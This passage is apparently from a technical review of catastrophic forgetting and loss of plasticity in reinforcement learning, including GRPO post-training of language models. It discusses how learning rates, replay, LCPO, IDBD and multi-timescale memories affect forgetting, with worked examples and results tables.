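Fine-tuning starts in room 1. For simplicity, each update follows the gradient of *p*₁, so at learning rate *a* it adds *a p*₁(1 − *p*₁) to both *x* and *b*. The agent sees almost nothing of room 2 until it can cross room 1 reasonably often, so the calculation ignores data from room 2 until the agent crosses room 1 in 10% of attempts.

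| Stage of fine-tuning | Updates | Success in room 1 | Success in room 2 if placed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 0 | almost 0% | 62% |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 68 | 10% | 15% |
| Learning rate 0.01, same number of updates | 68 | almost 0% | 58% |
| Learning rate 0.01, same success in room 1 | about 680 | 10% | 15% |

The probability of a correct move in room 2 falls only from 95% to 83%, but the agent needs ten correct moves in a row, so its success rate falls by three quarters. As in the two-weight example, holding the shared weight fixed would prevent this drop.

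Wołczyk and colleagues found similar effects in a simple task where an agent walks along a line to fetch an apple and then walks back. They pretrained a two-parameter policy on the return journey. The policy forgot more when the apple was farther away, because the agent then reached the return journey less often. It also forgot more when pretraining had made it rely mainly on a bias shared by both journeys.

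### NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge

NetHack is a dungeon game with many levels and a new layout each game. Wołczyk and colleagues started with a network trained on 115 billion recorded steps to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program. The network rarely left the first level, which is an example of an imperfect cloning gap. They fine-tuned it with a form of PPO, either alone or with one of three methods for preserving old behaviour.

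The methods included EWC, behavioural cloning and kickstarting. Behavioural cloning penalizes divergence from the pretrained policy on stored states, much as CLEAR does. Kickstarting applies the same penalty to states the current agent visits.

| Agent | Average NetHack score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained, no fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| Trained from scratch | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 |
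| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning lost almost all the benefit of pretraining. Kickstarting and behavioural cloning raised the score well above its starting level, so these agents did not preserve old skills merely by learning less. They needed the old skills to reach the states where they could learn more. However, they also trained without the usual bonus for varied actions, which may explain part of the difference from plain fine-tuning.

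To test skills deeper in the dungeon, Wołczyk and colleagues let AutoAscend play until it reached a chosen level, then handed the game to the fine-tuned agent. Both kickstarting and behavioural cloning consistently improved performance on level 4. On a level based on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, behavioural cloning worked better because its stored data included the puzzle. Kickstarting struggled there because its penalty applies only to data the agent collects, and the agent did not reach that level early in fine-tuning. Solving the puzzle unlocks equipment that matters later but brings no immediate reward, so the plain agent had little incentive to keep the skill.

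In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent was pretrained on the part of the game from Room 7 onwards and then fine-tuned on the whole game, which created a state coverage gap. Under plain fine-tuning, the agent's success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably while it was learning the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 again, but never returned to its original level. EWC and behavioural cloning both kept the Room 7 success rate stable, and behavioural cloning also led to faster learning and a higher final score than plain fine-tuning. Kickstarting failed in this setting because it made the agent imitate the pretrained policy in rooms where that policy had not been trained.

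### Why a lower learning rate may help less

When an experimenter fixes the number of updates in each context, a lower learning rate limits how far the weights can move before the old context returns. But within a single game, the agent often has to learn the close states before it can return to the far ones. If it learns ten times more slowly, it takes about ten times longer to return. In the two-room example, the smaller steps and the longer absence cancel out, and the agent arrives at room 2 with the same loss.

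Occasional early visits to room 2 would make little difference. The slow agent would make about ten times as many before it learned room 1, but learn only a tenth as much from each. Replay could even put the slow agent at a disadvantage because it takes longer to return to the old room. By then, a buffer that keeps only the latest million steps may have lost all experience from that room, while a fast agent's buffer may still contain some.

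Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, provide a theoretical test of this argument. They studied a policy with the same kind of shared weight as in the two-room example, but with both contexts always available. The agent receives a reward for each correct action. They considered the limit of very small learning rates, in which the average updates give

$$\dot p_1 = 2p_1^2(1-p_1)^2 - p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)$$

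Here $\dot p_1$ is the rate of change of *p*₁ per unit of training, where training is the number of updates times the learning rate. The first term is what the agent learns from context 1, and the second is interference from context 2. The equation for *p*₂ has the same form with the two contexts exchanged.

If *p*₁ is 0.5 and *p*₂ is 0.1, the equations give a rate of change of about +0.10 for *p*₁ and −0.006 for *p*₂. The agent gets worse in context 2 even though it still trains there, because the larger updates from context 1 outweigh those from context 2. Once it has mastered context 1, it rarely acts correctly in context 2, so it rarely receives the reward it needs to learn there. When the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, total performance improves over 600 times more slowly than when both are 0.5.

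This produces a long plateau before the agent learns context 2. Supervised learning removes the plateau, even though the contexts interfere just as much, because it supplies the correct answer however rarely the policy would choose it. Collecting data by choosing actions at random also removes it. Lowering the learning rate does not, because the equations already assume vanishingly small steps. The agent just needs more updates to follow the same path.

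Wołczyk and colleagues tested this indirectly. They pretrained a simulated robot arm on two tasks, then placed one to four new tasks ahead of those two in each episode, so that the agent had to learn the new ones first. The table shows forward transfer on one of the old tasks, pushing an object around a wall, as measured from learning curves.

| New tasks before the old ones | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | Behavioural cloning |
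|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Agents that spent longer away from the old tasks benefited less from pretraining, as the argument predicts, but the uncertainty is large. With one new task, the interval for plain fine-tuning ran from −0.19 to 0.43. Each additional task also gave the agent more to learn, which probably moved its weights farther, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of time away from that of new learning. When the old tasks came first in each episode, the agent visited them from the start and did not forget them.

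Neither Fedus and colleagues nor Wołczyk and colleagues report how forgetting changes with the learning rate. Wołczyk and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for both games and 0.001 for the robot tasks.

The argument above leaves out damage from noisy updates, which a lower learning rate could still reduce. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a single update to a DQN-type agent changed its preferred action in an average of about 9% of states across 15 Atari games. This also happened late in training and when they kept the data distribution fixed, so changes in the data were not the main cause. They suggest the cause is noisy updates to a network whose weights affect every state, and name large learning rates as one possible source of the noise. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) uses "churn"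 more broadly for unexpected changes in a network's outputs on states outside the training batch.

Much of this churn does no harm. In Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states after the score had levelled off. But some late updates can damage a learned behaviour. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) set a trained Pong agent's learning rate to zero, and its attempts at a heavily penalized action fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode.

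An agent that is still learning cannot stop its updates in this way, and it may benefit from some churn. Schaul and colleagues found that changes in the preferred action help an agent explore, often well enough to replace deliberate random actions. When they removed the random actions and let an older, rarely updated copy of the network choose the moves, performance collapsed in most of the games they tested. If a lower learning rate reduces churn, it could also reduce exploration and delay the agent's return to the states it has neglected.

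## Contexts that change without warning, and the cost of learning slowly

Often nothing signals that the context has changed. The wind picks up, a floor becomes slippery or the load on a server rises, and the agent has to infer the change from its data. Meanwhile, an agent with a low learning rate keeps acting on outdated estimates.

### Tracking a drifting quantity

The simplest case is an agent that estimates one drifting number from noisy readings. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. At each step, the true value shrinks to 0.9 of its size and then shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each reading adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent multiplies its old estimate by 0.9 and then moves it a fraction *a*, the learning rate, of the way towards the new reading.

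If *e* is the error of the estimate, one step changes it to

$$e \leftarrow (1-a)(0.9\,e + \text{push}) - a\cdot\text{noise}$$

In the long run the mean squared error is therefore

$$E(a) = \frac{0.25(1-a)^2 + a^2}{1-0.81(1-a)^2}$$

The first term in the numerator comes from drift that the agent has not yet followed, and the second comes from noise that it has fitted as if it were drift.

| Learning rate | Error from lag | Error from noise | Total |
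|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The best rate follows from a short argument. Just before a reading arrives, the agent's prediction has a mean squared error of *M* = 0.81*E* + 0.25, while the reading has one of 1. The best way to average two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its squared error. The reading then gets a weight of *M*/(*M* + 1), and the error of the average is also *M*/(*M* + 1). So *E* equals *a* at the best rate, which gives

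$$0.81a^2 + 0.44a - 0.25 = 0, \qquad a \approx 0.347$$

The best learning rate in Kumar and colleagues' simulations was also 0.35. No other kind of agent could do better in this environment, no matter how much of the past it stored.

The best learning rate would be 0.012 if the pushes were a tenth as large, or 0.96 if the noise were a tenth as large instead. An agent tuned to the small pushes would have an error of 1.16 if the pushes returned to their original size, hardly better than the 1.32 it would get by always guessing zero.

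### Forgetting and failure to adapt

In the tracking example, old readings are useful only as evidence about the present. Kumar and colleagues build their account of continual learning on this idea. They judge an agent with limited computation by its average reward over an endless run, and divide its error into forgetting and *implasticity*, the failure to take in useful new information.

Let *U* be the agent's memory before an update, *U*′ its memory afterwards, *O* the new observation and *F* everything the agent will observe later. I(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) is the information that *X* gives about *Y* beyond what *Z* already gives. For a supervised learner in a statistically steady stream of data, with inputs that do not depend on the past, the long-run error is

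$$\text{error} = \underbrace{I(F;\,U\mid U',O)}_{\text{forgetting}} + \underbrace{I(F;\,O\mid U')}_{\text{implasticity}}$$

Forgetting here means the loss of useful information that was in the old memory and is in neither the new memory nor the latest observation. Only information about the future counts, so losing a skill the agent will never need again is not forgetting. The forgetting scores in the earlier sections differ because they measure performance in old contexts whether or not those contexts return.

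By this definition, an agent that stores its estimate with unlimited precision forgets nothing at any learning rate below 1. For example, if the estimate is now 0.6, the last reading was 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, the previous estimate must have been 0.2. Real memory is finite, so Kumar and colleagues added noise to each stored estimate until the estimate held a fixed amount of information about the past. A higher learning rate requires more noise.

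In this limited agent, raising the learning rate from a low level increased forgetting and reduced implasticity, although both trends reversed slightly as the rate approached 1. The best rate was lower when the underlying quantity changed more slowly, but it did not depend on the size of the agent's memory.

Kumar and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits whose pixels and labels they shuffled differently for each task. Every second task was the same, and each task in between appeared only once. They measured accuracy on the current data throughout training. An agent that stored 1,000 examples forgot the one-off tasks much faster than an agent that stored up to a million, but the two had similar average accuracy.

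Another agent erased its weights and stored data after every task. This reduced its performance substantially when tasks lasted 2,000 steps but only slightly when they lasted 20,000, because it spent most of each longer task using what it had relearned. When each hidden layer had only ten units, this agent did better than the one that kept its weights and data, whose performance declined over time.

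*Forgetting is Everywhere* defines forgetting independently of performance. A learner generates imaginary data from its own predictions and then trains on them. These data contain nothing new, so on average they should leave the predictions unchanged. The learner's *propensity to forget* is the divergence between its predictions before and after this training. It is zero for a learner that ignores all data, and also for an exact Bayesian learner, which does learn, by updating a full probability distribution over possible explanations.

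A small calculation shows how the learning rate affects this measure. Suppose a learner predicts rewards with a mean of *v* and a fixed variance of 1, and updates *v* with learning rate *a*. Imaginary rewards move *v* up or down at random. After 40 of them, the predictions averaged over all possible runs have a variance of 1 + 40*a*². For a single future reward, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is 0.025 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.000004 at 0.01. Like the usual forgetting scores, this measure gives better results for a learner that hardly learns.

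The paper therefore compares forgetting with training efficiency, where a smaller area under the training-loss curve means greater efficiency. Across different momentum values and numbers of weights on a regression task, learners that forgot less than the most efficient ones adapted slowly, and those that forgot much more trained unstably. In the pole-balancing agent mentioned earlier, forgetting rose and fell with prediction error.

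These results support the claim that networks trained by gradient descent need some forgetting to learn efficiently, even when the data distribution never changes. They relate to the learning rate only indirectly, through momentum, which increases the effective step size. The Bayesian result also shows that forgetting is a consequence of approximate learning and that learning itself does not require it.

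### Holding the policy fixed in old contexts

An agent that can observe its context need not learn everything at the same speed. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2024) studies environments in which an outside process, such as wind or the requests arriving at a server, changes the dynamics. The agent observes this process but cannot influence it, and is not told when one context ends and another begins.

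An experiment on a three-by-three grid illustrates the problem. The agent loses one point per step, and the shortest route runs through the centre and gives a return of −3. Sometimes the centre holds a trap with a penalty of 10, and the best route is then a detour with a return of −5. The agent can see whether the trap is there. A network trained with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a policy-gradient method, forgot the short route almost immediately when the trap appeared at epoch 4,000. When the trap disappeared at epoch 16,000, the agent needed about 2,000 epochs to recover. An agent that used a table instead, with a separate row for each of the 18 combinations of square and trap presence, did not forget.

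Their method, Locally Constrained Policy Optimization (LCPO), makes a network behave more like the table. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The agent collects a fresh batch of experience with its current policy and calculates a policy-gradient update from it.
2. It samples old observations from a store and keeps those whose context lies further than a set distance from the fresh batch.
3. It looks for the weight change that most improves the return on the fresh batch while keeping the average KL divergence between the current and new policies on the old observations below a limit.
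4. It halves this change until it meets that limit and a second limit on how much the policy changes in the present context.

If too few old observations differ from the fresh batch, the agent skips the constraint. The agent never uses the old data as training examples, because it may have acted badly when it collected them, and copying those actions would bring the mistakes back. The limit on KL divergence applies only between each new policy and the one just before it, so many small changes could still add up to a large one.

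The two-weight example shows how this differs from slowing every update. If the agent must keep A's value fixed while it trains in B, it can change only the second weight, so each step at learning rate *a* removes a fraction 0.64*a* of B's error.

| Training in B | Steps until B's value is −0.90 or lower | A's value at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, learning rate 0.5 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Plain, learning rate 0.05 | about 54 | 0.10 |
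| A's value held fixed, learning rate 0.5 | 8 | 1.00 |

The constraint doubles the number of steps and preserves A completely, but it works only because A and B have different features. If the two contexts had identical features, holding the output for A fixed would also stop the agent from learning B.

Hamadanian and colleagues tested LCPO on five simulated control tasks with four wind patterns each. The agent saw the wind from the last three time steps. In another task, based on two real workloads, the agent set timeouts for slow requests in a server cluster. They compared LCPO with the on-policy methods A2C and TRPO, the off-policy methods SAC and DDQN (a variant of DQN), SAC with online EWC, and two methods that learned a model of the environment. They also compared it with an oracle that could train on every context as often as necessary before the test.

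The table averages the returns over the four wind patterns and takes the best oracle for each. For the server workloads, it gives the response time of the slowest requests, so lower is better. The ranges for LCPO cover three settings of the distance threshold.

| Environment | LCPO | A2C | DDQN | SAC | Online EWC | Best oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −292 | −325 | −491 | −398 | −362 | −281 |
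| Inverted pendulum | 33 | 30 | 31 | 19 | 4 | 41 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 81 | 78 | 70 | 62 | 36 | 100 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 298 | 259 | 144 | 183 | 30 | 303 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | −26 | −151 | −9 | −317 | −16 | −8 |
| Server workload 1 | 1,048–1,076 | 1,716 | 1,701 | 1,854 | 2,711 | 984 |
| Server workload 2 | 586–617 | 604 | 633 | 644 | 724 | 509 |

LCPO has the best average of these online methods on four of the five control tasks, and is clearly the best on the first workload. On Reacher, DDQN and online EWC beat it. Plain A2C comes close to LCPO on both inverted pendulums and on the second workload, so preventing forgetting made little difference there. Hamadanian and colleagues tuned the baselines for the control tasks on Pendulum alone, which may partly explain why online EWC did so badly on Hopper.

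LCPO needs little memory. In runs of 8 to 20 million observations, it did about as well storing 500 of them as storing 200,000. Methods that must first divide experience into contexts had more trouble. One, which starts a new policy whenever its model of the environment begins to fail, created three to seven policies in some experiments, depending only on the random seed.

None of the baselines relied on a lower learning rate alone, so the comparison does not measure how much that would have helped. In a drifting environment, a lower rate would also slow learning in the present context, where LCPO's main constraint leaves the policy free to change.

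### Losing the ability to learn

An agent may adapt slowly even at a suitable learning rate, because long training on changing data can make a network worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Comparing the agent with a freshly initialized network at the same learning rate helps to distinguish this problem from a rate that is too low. If the fresh network learns the new context equally slowly, the rate is probably too low, and if it learns much faster, the old network has lost plasticity. Measuring forgetting requires a separate test of the agent's performance in an earlier context.

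In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for moving forwards. They changed the friction between its feet and the floor every 2 million steps, drawing each new value between 0.02 and 2.00. To walk fast, the agent had to adjust its gait after every change.

Standard PPO learned well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Agents that kept their plasticity lost performance at each change and recovered afterwards. The best of these added L2 regularization and continual backpropagation to PPO. L2 regularization pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every step. Continual backpropagation keeps a running score of how much each hidden unit contributes and occasionally replaces the least useful one. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing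 weights of zero, so it does not affect the network's output at first. In one image network, continual backpropagation replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

PPO also collapsed when the friction never changed. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then fell, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Dohare and colleagues attribute this to the agent both forgetting a good way of walking and losing the plasticity to learn one again. Published experiments on such tasks typically stop after 3 million steps, too early to show the collapse.

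Dohare and colleagues also changed Adam, the optimizer in PPO, in a way that comes close to testing smaller steps. With standard settings, Adam's steps can reach several times the learning rate when gradients suddenly grow, as in the optimizer comparison above. The modified version averages the gradients and their squares over the same period of about 100 steps. The average gradient then can't exceed the square root of the average squared gradient, so no step can exceed the learning rate. The largest weight changes became much smaller and PPO did much better, but its performance still declined after the first two changes of friction.

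They varied the step size directly in supervised learning. In Continual ImageNet, a network learns to tell two classes of photographs apart, then two others, for 2,000 tasks. It makes 250 passes over the training images each time. Every step size led to a substantial loss of plasticity. An earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), describes the differences:

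| Step size | First tasks | After many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | training diverged after a few tasks | – |
| 0.01 | best on the first two tasks, then falling | below a linear network |
| 0.001 and 0.0001 | rising at first | slightly above a linear network |

A linear network, which has no hidden layers, reached about 77% accuracy on these tasks, while the deep network reached up to 89% on early ones. On 800 tasks with shuffled digits, accuracy likewise rose at first and then fell steadily at the step sizes tested. In a small regression problem with slowly changing inputs, errors also grew at every step size.

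A low learning rate can delay the loss of plasticity, but it did not prevent it in these experiments. The results also do not establish that a low rate preserves more plasticity for the same amount of learning. Smaller steps change the weights less per task, so the network may take more tasks to lose the same amount of plasticity.

In networks that lost plasticity, the weights grew, more hidden units became permanently inactive, and the remaining units became more alike. With a step size of 0.01, up to a quarter of the units in the digit network were inactive after 800 tasks. An inactive unit passes back no gradient, so a higher learning rate would not reactivate it.

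The remedies for loss of plasticity do not necessarily reduce forgetting. Continual backpropagation selects units to replace based on their usefulness on current data, so it may replace one that mattered only in an old context. Another drawback is that L2 regularization alone prevented PPO's decline only when it was so strong that the agent got stuck with a mediocre way of walking.

More recent work finds the same decline over longer runs. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) trained PPO on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, for 1.2 billion steps. The game changed every 15 million steps, and each change also scrambled the order of the input channels. Standard PPO gradually lost its ability to learn. An optimizer called AdamO preserved this ability with two types of hidden unit and gave similar results on a second set of arcade games.

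### A learning rate for each weight

A single learning rate is a compromise if some weights should stay as they are while others have to follow a change. In 1992 Richard Sutton proposed Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (IDBD), a method for linear learners that adjusts a separate rate for each weight. Let δ be the prediction error, $x_i$ the input to weight *i* and κ a small number that sets how fast the rates themselves change. At each step,

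$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \kappa\,\delta\,x_i h_i, \qquad a_i = e^{\beta_i}, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + a_i\,\delta\,x_i$$

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i\,\max(0,\,1-a_ix_i^2) + a_i\,\delta\,x_i$$

Here $h_i$ is a fading record of recent changes to the weight. If the latest correction points in the same direction as this record, the weight is lagging behind and its learning rate rises. If they point in opposite directions, the weight has been fitting noise or overshooting, and its rate falls. The exponential keeps every rate positive. *Learning to Accelerate by the Methods of Step-size Planning* (2022) adds that a rate should stay below $1/x_i^2$ for the method to work properly.

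*Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) contrasts IDBD with RMSProp and Adam. Those optimizers rescale each weight's step by a fixed rule, whereas IDBD changes its rates in the direction that reduces the prediction error. In one test, some of the correct weights stayed constant and others kept flipping. IDBD lowered the rates for the constant weights and kept them high for the flipping ones. In another test, with a single noisy signal, it followed the best learning rate as that rate changed. IDBD beat SGD, RMSProp and Adam on both tests.

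IDBD protects a weight only if the training data cause it to lower that weight's learning rate. During noiseless training in context A of the two-weight example, all the errors have the same sign, so IDBD would raise the first weight's rate. The agent would then enter B with a higher rate on the weight that A depends on, and would forget A faster. IDBD might learn to keep that rate low if A and B alternated often, but it cannot predict that A will return.

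When Kumar and colleagues gave IDBD a limited memory, the standard version settled on the wrong learning rate because it did not account for the extra storage noise that a higher rate requires. A corrected version found the best rate, but it had to be given the environment's rate of drift, information the method is supposed to make unnecessary. Their memory limit also left out the extra numbers that IDBD stores for each weight.

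### Memories with several timescales

Each weight can also hold more than one memory. Consider an estimate with a fast part *f*, which the agent uses, and a slow part *s* that pulls it back:

$$f \leftarrow f + 0.5(r-f) + 0.05(s-f), \qquad s \leftarrow s + 0.005(f-s)$$

Suppose long training in A has brought both parts to 1, and the agent then spends 20 steps in B, where the same estimate should be −1. The fast part falls to −0.83 and the slow part only to 0.84. If the agent then gets no data on this estimate for a while, the reward term drops out and the fast part drifts back towards 0.69. The table compares this with ordinary estimates with a single learning rate.

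| Type of estimate | After 20 steps in B | After a long pause |
|---|---|---|
| Single rate of 0.5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Single rate of 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Fast and slow parts | −0.83 | 0.69 |

The agent with two parts learns most of B and later recovers much of A without retraining, which neither single rate achieves. Some error remains in B because the slow part keeps pulling the agent back toward A. The protection is also temporary, since after 1,000 steps in B the slow part has reached −0.98 and nothing of A is left to recover. Adding even slower parts would protect A for longer.

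Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, gave reinforcement-learning agents a memory based on Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi's model of biological synapses, in which several interacting components change at different speeds. This memory reduced forgetting both between two simple tasks and within a single one. Unlike elastic weight consolidation (EWC), it needs no signal that a task has ended.

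The review *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) describes experiments in which Kaplanis and colleagues compared agents with the complex memory to ordinary agents. The agents alternated between balancing a pole on a cart (Cart-Pole) and catching falling objects (Catcher). Agents with the complex memory relearned Cart-Pole faster after a period of Catcher, while the ordinary agent could not relearn it at all. When the researchers removed the replay store and trained agents on Cart-Pole alone, only the agent with the complex memory learned the task. Ordinary agents failed across a wide range of learning rates, so their failure was not just the result of a badly chosen rate.

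*NeuroSynth* (2026) compares a biologically inspired memory of this kind with PPO and EWC on sequences in which no task returns, and concludes that consolidating memories may improve the balance between retention and new learning. Because tasks never return, the experiments measure what survives later training but not relearning, where Kaplanis and colleagues saw a clear advantage.

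## Language models that forget during reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models after pretraining, often to improve the models' reasoning. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. On mathematics or programming problems, a program called a verifier checks the finished answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

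Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that language models lose skills during reinforcement learning even when the set of problems is fixed and prompts are sampled at random. They call this endogenous forgetting because changes in the model alter the data it learns from, much as a game-playing agent's progress does.

### From sampled answers to a training signal

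Shen and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the current model writes a group of *G* answers, usually 8 or 16, and the verifier gives each one a reward *R*. The advantage of answer *i* is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

The update makes tokens more probable in answers with positive advantages and less probable in answers with negative ones, within the same kind of limit as in PPO. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The original GRPO also divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*.

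If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The prompt then contributes nothing to the update. For a model that solves a problem with probability *p*, *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance of a mixed group as

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With groups of eight, this probability is 99% at *p* = 0.5, 57% at 0.1 or 0.9, and 8% at 0.01 or 0.99. Groups without a signal are common in practice. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) found that they made up 74% of all groups on a set of programming problems.

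A fixed dataset therefore produces changing training data. Early on, the training signal comes mostly from problems that the model sometimes solves. These stop contributing once the model solves them consistently, and *DAPO* (2025) found that the number of prompts with all-correct answers keeps rising during training. Harder problems start contributing once the model begins to solve them. The model also writes the answers it trains on, so they change as it learns.

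Updates from the active problems still change the weights that the model uses to solve the inactive ones. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) retested problems on which all of a model's answers had been correct. In 269 of 1,275 such reviews, about 21%, some answers were now wrong. A small drop can correct itself, because the group again contains both right and wrong answers and so provides a training signal. But if the success rate falls to one in a thousand, only 0.8% of groups of eight will contain a correct answer, and the model will need about 125 visits to the problem, on average, to produce one.

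### Attained gain and unrecovered loss

Average accuracy can hide such losses, so Shen and colleagues split its change into two parts. Let *m*(*q*, *t*) be the probability that the model at checkpoint *t* solves problem *q* in one attempt. *Attained gain* is the rise from the initial success rate to the best one so far, and *unrecovered loss* is the fall from that best rate to the current one, both averaged over problems:

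$$\text{attained gain} = \operatorname{avg}_q\left[\max_{s\le t} m(q,s) - m(q,0)\right]$$

$$\text{unrecovered loss} = \operatorname{avg}_q\left[\max_{s\le t} m(q,s) - m(q,t)\right]$$

Gain minus loss is the net change in average accuracy. An invented example with three problems shows how the parts can diverge.

| Problem | Start | Midway | End | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
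| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

In the example, average accuracy rises at every test, yet the model ends up unable to solve two of the three problems. The loss shows up in pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, rises from 20% to 30%, while pass@64 falls from almost 100% to 33%.

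Unrecovered loss is the drop from the best earlier score, computed separately for each problem, and lucky test results inflate it in the same way. As a check, Shen and colleagues split the test answers in half, using one half to pick the best checkpoint and the other to score it. This version can understate forgetting but does not, on average, exaggerate it. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) earlier counted problems that a model solved at some point in training but not at the end, without measuring partial losses.

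### The same answers in two orders

To isolate the effect of the changing data in reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues saved all the answers with positive advantages from GRPO runs. They then trained two copies of the starting model to imitate these answers, making one pass through them. One copy saw the answers in their original order and the other in random order. The learning rate was 0.00001 for both.

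The tasks were logic puzzles (about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie), competition mathematics, and short programs. Scores in the table are percentages or percentage points, with results for the original order first and the random order second.

| Task and model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0 / 47.9 | 79.6 / 79.2 | 54.0 / 48.6 | 9.5 / 7.2 |
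| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.2 / 26.0 | 51.9 / 59.4 | 15.6 / 14.0 | 7.9 / 3.6 |
| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B | 21.5 / 22.2 | 46.8 / 52.1 | 16.5 / 14.3 | 7.3 / 4.4 |
| Programs, Qwen2.5-3B | 66.1 / 64.8 | 84.7 / 85.1 | 28.4 / 25.4 | 4.7 / 2.9 |
| Programs, Llama3.2-3B | 53.2 / 57.0 | 71.2 / 77.6 | 41.8 / 37.5 | 12.4 / 4.3 |
| Programs, Qwen3-1.7B | 61.7 / 62.8 | 77.6 / 79.3 | 36.8 / 33.4 | 7.3 / 2.8 |

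Shuffling reduced unrecovered loss in all six cases. The answers and the learning rate were the same, so the order of the data must account for the difference. Shuffling also lowered attained gain in every case, but in four of them the shuffled models lost so much less after their peak that they still finished with higher accuracy. In the other two, the puzzles and one programming case, shuffling reduced gain more than it reduced forgetting, so the shuffled models finished with lower accuracy.

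The same pattern appeared when Shen and colleagues added the successful answers from all-correct groups, so mastered problems dropping out of training is not the only cause of forgetting. In the Llama programming case, both copies fitted the newest answers about equally well, but the copy trained in the original order gradually came to fit its older answers less well.

### Replaying past successes

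During reinforcement learning, a model can store its correct answers and train on them again, though it cannot shuffle answers it has not yet written. Shen and colleagues added a second term to GRPO, with a weight of 0.1, that raises the probability of stored correct answers. Their method favours problems with a low recent success rate. After a problem is replayed, its chance of being selected drops to zero and then recovers gradually over one pass through the dataset.

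The table gives five of the eight comparisons. Each of the first two columns lists the scores before training, after standard GRPO, and after GRPO with replay, in that order. Each of the last two lists the values for standard GRPO and then for GRPO with replay.

| Task and model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.7 / 34.4 / 41.3 | 77.3 / 68.8 / 75.5 | 28.2 / 22.1 | 17.5 / 4.5 |
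| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B | 12.3 / 19.7 / 19.9 | 60.2 / 42.7 / 57.8 | 15.1 / 9.3 | 7.7 / 1.7 |
| Programs, Llama3.2-3B | 23.8 / 60.5 / 59.6 | 80.8 / 69.8 / 77.9 | 45.8 / 42.4 | 9.1 / 6.6 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5 / 93.4 / 96.6 | 76.4 / 98.0 / 100.0 | 92.6 / 92.6 | 5.7 / 2.4 |
| Cryptarithm, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.4 / 31.8 / 58.6 | 22.4 / 31.8 / 59.4 | 31.5 / 59.9 | 0.2 / 1.7 |

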